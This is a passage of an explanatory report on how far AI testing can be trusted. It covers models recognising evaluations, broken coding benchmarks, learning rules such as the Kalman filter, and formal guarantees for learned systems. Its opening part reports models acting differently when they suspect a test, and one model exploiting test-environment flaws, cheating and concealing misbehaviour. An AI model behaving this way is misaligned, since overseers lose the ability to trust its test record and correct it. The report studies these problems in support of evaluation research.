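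Researchers disagree about how much this recognition affects behaviour. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, deleting remarks about testing from a model's reasoning made it break rules covertly more often, and inserting such remarks made it do so less often. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's misaligned behaviour increased. Both results suggest that tests made these models look safer than they were. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, since it may behave badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

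Knecht and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result with open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Inserting or deleting remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that such remarks were also rare in 11 of 15 models, appearing in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition.

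The two sides studied different models and different behaviour, so both may be right. But deleting a remark doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested for that recognition with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a network. In all six models, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that this internal distinction grew with model size, across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. But a model can contain such a signal without its behaviour depending on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test and behaving differently are only weakly connected, though its detailed evidence on behaviour comes from a single model.

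A rough calculation shows when this would ruin a test record. In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the upper bound on its failure rate after n clean tests rises only slightly, from 3/n to 3.8/n. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 300/n, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how many tests the model recognises without stating this in its output, and Li and colleagues list measuring unprompted awareness as an open problem.

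Evaluators already have to make decisions without that number. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. This kind of hidden failure leads Dalrymple and colleagues to ask for proof.

### When the test is wrong

Relying on test results also means assuming that the tests grade solutions correctly. SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, contains 500 programming tasks that experts had checked for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most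 common fault was that tests rejected correct solutions over details the task description didn't mention, such as the name of a function.

OpenAI also found errors that favoured the models. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or published solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The company stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

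OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and that engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

Frontier models had raised their pass rate on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all 249 broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have passed more than 66%, so models must have passed many of them. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories. Errors in opposite directions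 may partly cancel in the total, but they can't be relied on to do so. An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake when a developer uses scores to decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

The treatment of cheating can matter even more than broken tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, expresses ability as a *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depends on what one does with those attempts:

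| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, as Opus evidently could in most cases. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may therefore underestimate the model's ability, while counting them all as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

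Even without cheating, the scale is uncertain for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

### Repairing the assumptions

Developers can keep their tests secret and have experts write new ones, as OpenAI now recommends. A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has published, so a pass on a secret test is better evidence of ability. The tests still need checking, because secret tests can also reject correct answers.

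Varied tests may also be harder to recognise. *Rephrasing reduces eval awareness* reports a preliminary experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped identifying questions from mathematics data sets as tests once they had been reworded. Mathematics questions are easy to disguise, but it is much harder to invent a believable situation in which a model could do serious damage. Hobbhahn says that making the model believe in the situation has become a separate phase of Apollo's work.

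Testers can avoid inventing some of the test material by starting from real conversations. Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025), at OpenAI, delete the last reply in a conversation and have the new model write another. The test cases resemble those in use, which reduces distribution shift and should make it harder for the model to recognize the test. But the earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that differences due to the original model persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages.

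In a *staged release*, a developer gives the system to a small group of users first. The mix of test cases then matches real use, at least for those users at that time. Jones and colleagues note that a staged release doesn't account for later changes in what people ask. It also does little to rule out rare failures. Ten thousand conversations without a failure support an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion requests.

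Monitoring after release covers the cases that occur in actual use, and far more of them than any test can. This helps with distribution shift and rare failures, but only if someone notices the failures and the first one is survivable. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' prompts, which could give a warning before the first harmful answer.

A clean monitoring record can be ambiguous, though. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that worse tendencies would be noticed too. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that telling whether a model behaves better or just hides its faults requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional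 test before release doesn't provide.

Evidence from inside a model can help check the assumption that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked because they had trained the behaviour into the model. Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model behaves when it isn't being tested, and suppressing one sign of a test may leave others intact. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy could make a model's awareness of being tested less visible without reducing it. Outside researchers usually can't try these methods on the most capable models, because the companies keep the parameters private.

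## Is treating deviations as probabilistic evidence different from correcting errors?

A learning system changes when its predictions are wrong. The *deviation* is the observed value minus the predicted one. In *error-correcting learning*, the system changes its parameters in proportion to the deviation, so as to reduce it. In *probabilistic refinement*, the system keeps a probability distribution over possible parameter values, and each deviation makes some values more probable and others less.

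In simple cases, a learner that treats deviations as probabilistic evidence makes the same corrections as one that just corrects errors. The probabilistic learner also records its uncertainty, so someone who has to approve it might trust it more, but that record is only as reliable as the learner's assumptions about the world.

### Learning by correcting errors

The simplest error-correcting rule is

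new estimate = old estimate + step size × deviation.

Suppose a car estimates that its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s² and then measures 3. The deviation is −2, so with a step size of 0.5 the new estimate is 4. If the next measurement is 3.4, the deviation is −0.6 and the estimate falls to 3.7. At 20 m/s, the car should now allow 54 metres to stop instead of 40. The car stores only the latest estimate, not the earlier estimates or measurements.

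Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published this rule in 1960 for a machine that classified patterns. It is also known as the *delta rule*. When a prediction is a weighted sum of several inputs, each weight changes by

step size × deviation × input,

so an input of zero leaves its weight alone. According to Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping it simple*, engineers still use the rule to cancel noise on telephone lines.

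The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner arrived at the same rule in 1972 as a theory of how animals learn. If a dog hears a bell before it gets food, the link between bell and food grows by a fraction of the difference between the food received and the food expected. The theory explains an effect called blocking. If a light already predicts the food perfectly, the dog learns little about a bell added later, because the food doesn't deviate from what the dog expects.

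In a network with several layers, most parameters affect the output only through other parameters. *Backpropagation* calculates how much each parameter contributed to the deviation, working back from the output layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by a and then by b, with a = 2 and b = 1. For an input of 1, it outputs 2. If the right answer is 3, the deviation is 1. A small increase in b raises the output by a = 2 times that amount, and a small increase in a raises it by b = 1 times that amount. With a step size of 0.1, b therefore grows by 0.2 and a by 0.1. The new output is 2.1 × 1.2 = 2.52, so the deviation has roughly halved.

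Large networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each correction from a small random sample of the training data. O'Reilly calls it the "effectively universal standard" for the best current models in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026). His argument about the brain is deliberately provocative, but this remark about engineering practice is much less controversial.

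### Where the step size comes from

The delta rule doesn't tell anyone which step size to use. Probabilistic refinement calculates one, starting from Bayes' theorem. For a parameter θ and an observation y,

P(θ | y) is proportional to P(y | θ) × P(θ).

Here P(θ) is the probability of a parameter value before the observation, P(y | θ) is the probability of the observation if that value is right, and P(θ | y) is the updated probability.

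Suppose the car's estimate of 5 m/s² has a variance of 1, and the measurements have random errors that also have a variance of 1. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the updated distribution is normal too, and the car needs to store only its mean and variance. The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, updates both. With σ² for the variance of the estimate and r² for the variance of the measurement error, its equations are

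K = σ² / (σ² + r²)

new mean = old mean + K × deviation

new variance = (1 − K) × σ².

For the measurement of 3, K is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the mean moves from 5 to 4 and the variance falls to 0.5. For the measurement of 3.4, K is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3, so the mean moves to 3.8 and the variance falls to 0.33.

The second line of the filter is the delta rule, with K as the step size. The more uncertain the estimate is compared with the measurement, the larger the step. As measurements accumulate, the steps shrink to 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and the estimate is the average of the measurements, with the starting value counted as one of them: (5 + 3 + 3.4)/3 = 3.8.

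An average doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, but a fixed step gives more weight to whatever came last:

| Learning rule | Measurements 3, then 3.4 | Measurements 3.4, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 4.0, then 3.8 | 4.2, then 3.8 |
| Fixed step of 0.5 | 4.0, then 3.7 | 4.2, then 3.6 |

The fixed step would be right for a different road, one where the true deceleration drifts between measurements and each drift adds 0.5 to the variance. The first measurement lowers the variance to 0.5 and the drift raises it back to 1, so K is 0.5 for every measurement. The Kalman filter for this road therefore gives 4.0 and then 3.7, as the fixed step does. An engineer who picks a fixed step in effect assumes a rate at which the world changes, perhaps without noticing.

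Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, treats the step size, the Kalman filter's K and the number of times a network trains on an example as measures of how much a learner trusts an observation. He points out that this trust need not depend on accuracy alone. A company that wants to stop discriminating might give little weight to its past hiring decisions when training a system to screen applicants, even if its records of them are perfectly accurate. A formula based on measurement noise would not produce such a low weight.

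### Rules with exceptions

The same relationship holds for rules that are usually true, such as "cars stop at red lights". A learner can represent its uncertainty about how often such a rule holds with a *Beta distribution*, which is set by two numbers, a and b. Each car that stops adds 1 to a, and each car that doesn't adds 1 to b. The estimated probability that the next car will stop is a/(a + b).

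A learner with a = 9 and b = 1 puts this probability at 0.90. After one exception, b is 2 and the estimate is 9/11, or 0.82. The delta rule gives the same answer if an exception counts as 0 and the step size is 1/11:

0.90 + (1/11) × (0 − 0.90) = 0.82.

A learner with a = 90 and b = 10 also starts at 0.90, but one exception lowers its estimate only to 0.89, because the step is now 1/101. An error-correcting learner that stores only the number 0.90 can't distinguish these two situations. Ordinary neural networks have the same limitation. An output of "90% likely to stop" is a network's prediction for one fixed set of parameters, and it doesn't show how much the prediction would change if the network had seen slightly different training data.

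By contrast, a single exception refutes a strict rule such as "cars always stop at red lights". A learner can only consider the strict rule if it gives that rule some probability of its own. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that every car stops, and a 50% probability that some unknown proportion do, with all proportions equally likely. After 1,000 cars have stopped, the probability of the strict rule is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. If the next car drives through, the strict rule's probability drops to zero and stays there, but the probability that the following car stops falls only slightly, to 99.8%.

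A specification is a strict rule, so one counterexample refutes it even if the predicted failure rate hardly changes. No finite number of confirmations raises the probability that the specification holds to 100%.

The observation may also be wrong. If the camera misreports one car in a thousand, a single reported exception lowers the probability of the strict rule only from 99.9% to about 99.8%. Someone would have to check the recording before rejecting the rule.

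### Sharing the blame

With more than one parameter, uncertainty not only sets the step size but also lets evidence about one parameter change the estimate of another. Suppose a car brakes 1 m/s² more weakly than expected on a day when the road is wet and the brake pads are worn. Later it brakes just as weakly on a wet road with new pads. An engineer would now attribute more of the first shortfall to the water and less to the worn pads, even though the pads were new on the second trip.

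The Kalman filter does this too. Suppose each cause's estimated effect starts at 0 with a variance of 1, and the measurement error also has a variance of 1. After the first trip, the filter attributes 0.33 m/s² to each cause. It also records a negative *covariance* between them, which means that if one effect is larger than estimated, the other is probably smaller. After the second trip, the estimate for water rises to 0.60 and the one for worn pads falls to 0.20.

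The delta rule with a step of 1/3 also attributes 0.33 to each cause after the first trip. On the second trip, the input for worn pads is zero, so that estimate stays at 0.33. If the trips had happened in the opposite order, the delta rule's final estimate for the pads would have been 0.22. The Kalman filter gives 0.60 for the other cause and 0.20 for the pads in either order.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in experiments and call it *backward blocking*. Subjects learn that two signals together predict a reward, then that one of them predicts it alone, and afterwards respond less to the other. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, shows that the Kalman filter accounts for this and several related results that the Rescorla–Wagner theory can't explain.

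Another of these is *latent inhibition*. An animal that has often heard a tone with no reward is slower to learn later that the tone predicts one. Under the Rescorla–Wagner delta rule, the unrewarded tones should change nothing, because the animal expected no reward and got none. In the Kalman filter, each of those tones leaves the estimate at zero but reduces its variance, so the absence of a deviation still counts as evidence. The delta rule cannot record this evidence because it stores no variance. Starting from the same variances as before, nine such tones would reduce the filter's first step towards the reward from 0.5 to 0.09.

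Gershman also explains that the two approaches are closely related. The Rescorla–Wagner rule converges on the weights that make the observed rewards most probable, provided its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. It is therefore already a statistical method, but it keeps only a single best estimate and does not track how uncertain that estimate is.

These results are better evidence about animals than about which rule an engineer should use. Even the evidence about animals is indirect, because Gershman's simulations assume that an animal's responses depend only on the reward it expects. He says this assumption is useful but certainly false.

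### From one parameter to a neural network

The Kalman filter is exact for sums of a few terms, such as those involved in brakes and bells. For neural networks, Ollivier (2017) proved a precise link between the probabilistic and error-correcting approaches in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*.

The path that ordinary gradient descent takes depends on the units an engineer chooses. For example, a network can learn differently if black and white are coded as 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. The *natural gradient* avoids this by measuring the size of a parameter change by how much it alters the network's predictions. The *extended Kalman filter* adapts the Kalman filter to curved relationships by approximating them with a straight line at each step. Ollivier showed that when the extended filter estimates a network's fixed parameters, it makes exactly the same updates as the natural gradient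 with step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in the braking example.

He also showed that a constant step size corresponds to a fading-memory filter, which gives older observations progressively less weight. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019) extends the correspondence to systems whose state changes over time.

The two methods are exactly equivalent, but neither applies Bayes' theorem exactly when the network is nonlinear, because the extended Kalman filter is then only an approximation.

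A broader unification comes from Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*. They look for the probability distribution q over parameters that minimises

(average error under q) − (entropy of q).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term favours parameters that fit the data, and the second stops the distribution from shrinking to a single point. Different restrictions on q produce different well-known algorithms.

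Khan and Rue derive gradient descent, for example, by making two simplifications. They let q be a normal distribution with a movable mean and a fixed spread, and they replace the average error over the whole distribution with the error at its mean. Letting the spread change as well gives Newton's method, which takes shorter steps where the error curves sharply. Deriving Adam, a popular method for training large networks, requires a separate spread for each parameter and several further approximations.

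Khan and Rue don't claim that this derivation explains why the algorithms work well. Their result also gives no reason to trust the uncertainty of a network trained by gradient descent, because the spread in the derivation is a constant fixed in advance and would be the same after ten examples as after ten million. Ordinary training is "approximately Bayesian" in this sense, but the approximation leaves out any estimate of uncertainty from the data, which would interest someone who has to approve the system.

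*Variational* training learns a mean and a spread for each parameter and averages the error over parameter values drawn from that distribution. This favors broad valleys in the error over narrow dips, where a tiny change in a parameter would spoil the predictions. Khan and Rue derive such a method by restoring this averaging to an Adam-like algorithm. They report that averaging improves both the uncertainty estimates and robustness.

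The main obstacle to going further is memory. The covariance that let the car attribute less of the error to worn pads and more to water requires one number for every pair of parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ of these numbers, or roughly 60 million gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing one spread per parameter only doubles the memory needed for the parameters, but it omits all the covariances. In the braking example, a learner with separate spreads would leave the estimate for worn pads at 0.33 after the second trip, as the delta rule does.

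O'Reilly notes that gradient descent can also train variational models, so engineers can get a distribution over parameters while still using error correction. But as long as engineers train the leading models by ordinary gradient descent, those models contain only one value for each parameter and no record of how uncertain it is.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

A sensor may report a probability instead of a measurement. Suppose a car's software estimates a 20% probability that the road is wet, and then its camera software reports 80%. Probability theory has two rules for updating the first estimate, named after Judea Pearl and Richard Jeffrey.

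Pearl's rule weighs the report against the earlier estimate. The odds of a wet road were 1 to 4, the report favours "wet" by 4 to 1, and the product is even odds, or 50%. Jeffrey's rule adopts the reported 80% and adjusts everything else to fit. This is error correction with a step size of 1:

0.2 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8.

If the camera repeats its report, Pearl's rule moves the estimate to 80%, and a third report moves it to 94%. Jeffrey's rule keeps it at 80%, because the estimate no longer deviates from the report. If a later report is 30%, Jeffrey's rule moves the estimate to 30%, so the order of the reports affects the result under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's.

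The right choice depends on what the 80% means. If the software based it only on the image, the report is new evidence, and Pearl's rule correctly combines it with the car's prior estimate. If the software had already allowed for how often roads are wet, applying Pearl's rule would count that information twice, and the car should adopt the 80% as it stands. It would also be wrong to use Pearl's rule to count three reports from the same image as independent evidence. Engineers who connect a learned sensor to a probabilistic controller have to find out which case applies, and they can't do that from the number alone.

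In *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, Jacobs (2021) proved that Pearl's rule never lowers the *validity* of the evidence, which is the average degree to which the evidence holds according to the learner's predictions. Jacobs also proved that Jeffrey's rule never increases the *divergence*, a standard measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the observed one. Neither rule always improves the other measure. In one of the paper's examples, Pearl's rule raises validity from 0.31074 to 0.31079, while Jeffrey's lowers it to 0.31019. Jeffrey's rule reduces the divergence to 0.221, while Pearl's leaves it at 0.240, no lower than before.

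Jacobs's result is a good reason not to treat using probabilities and correcting errors as opposites. Jeffrey's rule does both, and it can disagree with another rule that also follows from the laws of probability. His theorems cover single updates. He leaves open what happens when a learner repeats them many times, and which rule better describes the brain, although theories in which the brain minimises its prediction errors suggest it is Jeffrey's.

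### When none of the models is true

Bayes' theorem compares only the possibilities that a learner considers. When none of them is true, which statisticians call *misspecification*, the learner still updates its beliefs and its uncertainty still shrinks.

Suppose half of a car's trips are on dry roads, where it brakes at 5 m/s², and half are on wet roads, where it brakes at 3 m/s². The car's Kalman filter assumes a single deceleration plus random measurement error. After 1,000 measurements, its estimate is about 4.0 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.03. The filter calculates that the deceleration almost certainly lies between 3.9 and 4.1, which is wrong for both kinds of road. On a wet road at 20 m/s, the car would allow 50 metres to stop but need 67. An error-correcting rule with small steps would also settle near 4, but it wouldn't attach a false margin of error to the result.

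A filter that assumes nothing changes does even worse after a sudden change. Suppose the car has made 99 measurements averaging 5 m/s² and then drives onto ice, where it measures 1 m/s² ten times in a row. The Kalman filter's estimate is still 4.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. With a fixed step of 0.5, the estimate is within 0.01 of the correct value. On the dry road, however, the fixed step keeps moving the estimate in response to measurement errors, so it is typically off by about 0.6 m/s², compared with 0.1 for the filter.

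Ollivier reports that fading memory, which is equivalent to larger steps, often improves the performance of Kalman filters, especially when the data don't follow the model. Widrow and Hoff claimed that their rule tolerates most violations of its assumptions about random errors, and according to Milin and colleagues, they expected trouble only when the errors had a correlation above 0.8. A crude rule that makes few assumptions can thus do better than a refined one whose assumptions are false, though on the ice a Kalman filter that allowed for drift would also have done well.

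The Kalman filter's variance doesn't depend on the deviation, so its uncertainty shrinks by the same amount after a huge deviation as after a perfect prediction. After the measurement of 3, the variance fell from 1 to 0.5, and it would have fallen just as far after a measurement of 5 or −100. More flexible models can also learn the size of the measurement error, so that a large deviation increases their uncertainty, but they rely on their own assumptions.

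Engineers can catch some of these failures by checking whether the deviations are as large as the model predicts. On the first icy measurement, the deviation of −4 is about four times its expected standard deviation. If the filter's assumptions were right, a deviation that large would occur about once in 16,000 measurements. This check tests the model as a whole, which the updating rule doesn't do. It would miss the mixture of wet and dry roads at first, because a single deviation of 1 m/s² is ordinary when the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. Engineers would detect the mixture only by looking for a pattern across many deviations.

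Neither learning rule proves anything about the learned model. After measurements of 3 and 3.4 m/s², the car's filter gives a probability of about 8% that the brakes deliver less than 3 m/s². Engineers can base safety bounds on this probability, and an error-correcting learner doesn't provide one. But the 8% depends on the prior, the assumed measurement error and the assumption that the road stays the same. A mathematician could prove that the software calculates the probability correctly, much as Selsam and colleagues did for gradients, but the 8% could still be wrong if the car has driven onto ice.

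## Can the learning procedure be guaranteed when its result cannot be checked?

The proof for Certigrad, the verified training system, shows that the software computes its gradients correctly, but it doesn't show how good the trained model will be. Other theorems bound a model's error rate without anyone inspecting the model. They concern how the model was obtained, and each relies on an assumption about where the data come from or what the world could be like.

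### Probably approximately correct

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the basic form of guarantee in 1984. A learning procedure is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, given enough examples, it has at least a probability 1 − δ of returning a model with an error rate of at most ε. In symbols,

P(L(h) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where h is the learned model and L(h) is its probability of making a mistake on a new example from the same source. "Approximately" allows for the model's rare mistakes, and "probably" allows for an unlucky set of training examples.

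Suppose a procedure chooses a car's braking rule from N possible rules, and returns one that makes no mistakes on n independent recorded drives. A rule with an error rate above ε gets through n drives with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most N such rules, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

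With a single rule and δ = 5%, the formula reduces to the rule of three: 300 clean drives support an error rate of at most 1%. With 1,000 rules to choose from, the same bound requires about 990 clean drives, because at least one bad rule is more likely to fit the data by luck when there are more rules to try. The formula doesn't depend on how the procedure searches or on whether anyone can understand the rule it finds.

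The formula is useless for most neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the formula requires 2.2 billion examples to guarantee an error rate of 1%. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has only 60,000 training images. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if its upper limit on the error rate is 100% or higher.

### Certificates for neural networks

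*PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the number of possible networks with a measure of how far training moved from a starting point. The engineer fixes a reference distribution Q⁰ over the parameters before seeing the data used for the bound. Training then produces another distribution Q, and the network draws new parameters from Q for each prediction. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖Q⁰) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

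for every Q at once. Here L̂(Q) is the error rate on the n examples, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different Q is from Q⁰. Because the bound holds for every Q, the engineer may choose Q after looking at the data.

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on MNIST to minimise bounds of this kind. In one experiment, they centred Q⁰ on random parameters. The trained network got 5.35% of its training images wrong, and the formula above would bound its true error rate at about 28%. A tighter version gave a certificate of 21.65%, while the error rate on 10,000 test images was 5.13%. They then trained the starting point on part of the data and calculated the certificate from the rest, which gave a certificate of 1.55% and a test error of 1.04%.

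The second certificate is close enough to the test result to be useful, but the theory of training contributes little to it. The starting network already had a test error of 1.04%, and later training hardly changed it, so the remaining data served much like an ordinary test set. The certificate also applies only to the network that draws new parameters for each image. In the first experiment, a network fixed at the average parameters made half as many test errors as the one with random parameters, but the certificate doesn't formally cover it.

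Despite the name, this doesn't require a Bayesian learner. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues explain that the "prior" Q⁰ is just a reference and that the "posterior" Q can be any distribution, not necessarily one derived from Q⁰ by Bayes' theorem. They found Q by gradient descent, so error-correcting learning can have the same kind of guarantee as probabilistic refinement. A badly chosen Q⁰ makes the bound loose but leaves it valid, whereas the car's 8% probability of weak brakes can be wrong if its prior is wrong.

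Researchers have extended these bounds to language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they depend on compressing the models. According to the paper, earlier bounds covered only compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the effect of later training on tasks with checkable answers, provided that the change since the model's initial training can be compressed enough. The rest of the model does not need a short description.

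A low average error rate can still hide a systematic failure. A digit reader with a certificate of 1.55% could misread every seven with a crossbar, if such sevens made up 1.5% of the digits. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, contrast the average loss with the worst loss over all inputs,

L* = sup L(x),

where L(x) is the expected loss on input x and sup means the highest value that any input can approach or reach. They describe experiments in which language-type networks solved every new logic problem drawn from the training distribution, then did no better than chance on problems drawn from another. György and colleagues want researchers to aim for *exact learning*, which is correct on every valid input. They propose this for deductive reasoning, where clear rules define the right answer, and accept that it is impossible in areas such as image recognition,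 where only the data define it.

### Procedures that can return nothing

Someone approving a system often cares about one particular kind of bad behaviour more than about average error. In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerated probability δ. If a(D) is the model that the algorithm a returns from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

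P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm divides its data into two parts. It uses one to find a candidate model and the other to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

For the car, g could be the rate of late braking minus 1%. With δ = 5%, a candidate passes if it brakes in time on all 300 drives not used to train it. The candidate can come from any learner, even one nobody understands.

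Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of about 43,000 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The researchers required the average errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points, with 95% confidence. Their algorithms returned no solution when given little data, but with more data they found models that met the requirement with only a small loss of accuracy.

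An algorithm that never returns a model also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee doesn't show that the algorithm is useful. The guarantee applies only to a single run. If a team gets no solution, it will probably change something and try again. A candidate that is just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, so if the team tries 14 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Even with new test data for each attempt, the team would have to divide δ by 14 to keep that chance at or below 5%, which raises the requirement from 300 clean drives to about 560. The PAC formula gives the same number for a choice among 14 rules.

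The acceptance test is ordinary empirical validation. The theorem adds that the whole procedure, which can reject a model, limits the chance of approving a bad one. Like the rule of three, it assumes that the test data come from the same source as the cases the model handles in use.

### A trusted model with a learned correction

Engineers who control machines usually know some of the physics and need to learn only what their equations leave out. They can write

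next state = f(state, action) + g(state, action),

where f is the model they trust, called the *nominal model*, and g is its deviation from reality. The system learns g from the differences between predictions and observations. To use it safely, the engineers need a band that contains the true deviation, and a controller that is safe for every value in the band.

In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2013), Anil Aswani and colleagues fix the band of allowed deviations in advance. Their controller considers only actions that are safe for every deviation in the band, then uses the learned model to choose the one that should perform best. If the learned model is wrong, performance may suffer, but the safety proof holds as long as the true deviation stays inside the band.

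In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues learn the band itself with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state and action. The system first explores only where it could recover from any deviation in the band. Its measurements narrow the band, so it can explore further. In a simulation, a neural-network controller learned to balance a pendulum upright without letting it fall. The proof assumes that the true deviation is smooth to a known degree, since otherwise a measurement in one state could not be used to estimate the deviation in another.

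The braking car shows how much depends on the band. After its two measurements, the Kalman filter estimated a deceleration of 3.8 m/s² with a variance of 0.33, which is a standard deviation of about 0.58. At 20 m/s, the car could plan for any of these:

| Assumption | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right | 3.8 m/s² | 53 m |
| The estimate is too high by two standard deviations | 2.65 m/s² | 76 m |
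| The road is icy | 1 m/s² | 200 m |

Allowing for two standard deviations adds 23 metres, which would be enough on the wet road where the brakes deliver 3 m/s², but far too little on ice. The filter calculates a chance of about one in 1.6 million that the deceleration is 1 m/s² or less. That probability comes from assuming that a single deceleration applies everywhere and that the uncertainty about it follows a normal distribution, not from any evidence that ice is so rare.

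If engineers fix the band in advance, they can include ice even if the car has never measured it. The car would always have to leave 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it had only 76 metres, it would have to slow down to about 44 km/h, even on a dry summer road. A learned band allows the car to drive faster, but only by relying on the data to rule out ice.

### A bound on the probability of harm

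Bands work for quantities such as deceleration. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to whole theories of the world. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the probability is too high. The system needs data that contain information about harm, but nobody has to define harm formally.

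Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right but could be outvoted. Following whichever member predicts the most harm would be safe, but a large enough committee will always include someone who predicts disaster. They therefore use the theory that predicts the most harm among those that are still credible. A theory is credible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories.

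Suppose the car considers three theories: the road is dry (90% probability), wet (9%) or icy (1%). It proposes to keep driving at 20 m/s until it is 70 metres from an obstacle, which is safe on a dry or wet road but causes a crash on ice. Averaging over the theories gives a 1% probability of harm. If α is 5%, the icy theory doesn't count as credible and the bound on harm is zero. If α is 0.4%, it does, so the bound is 100% and the guardrail blocks the plan.

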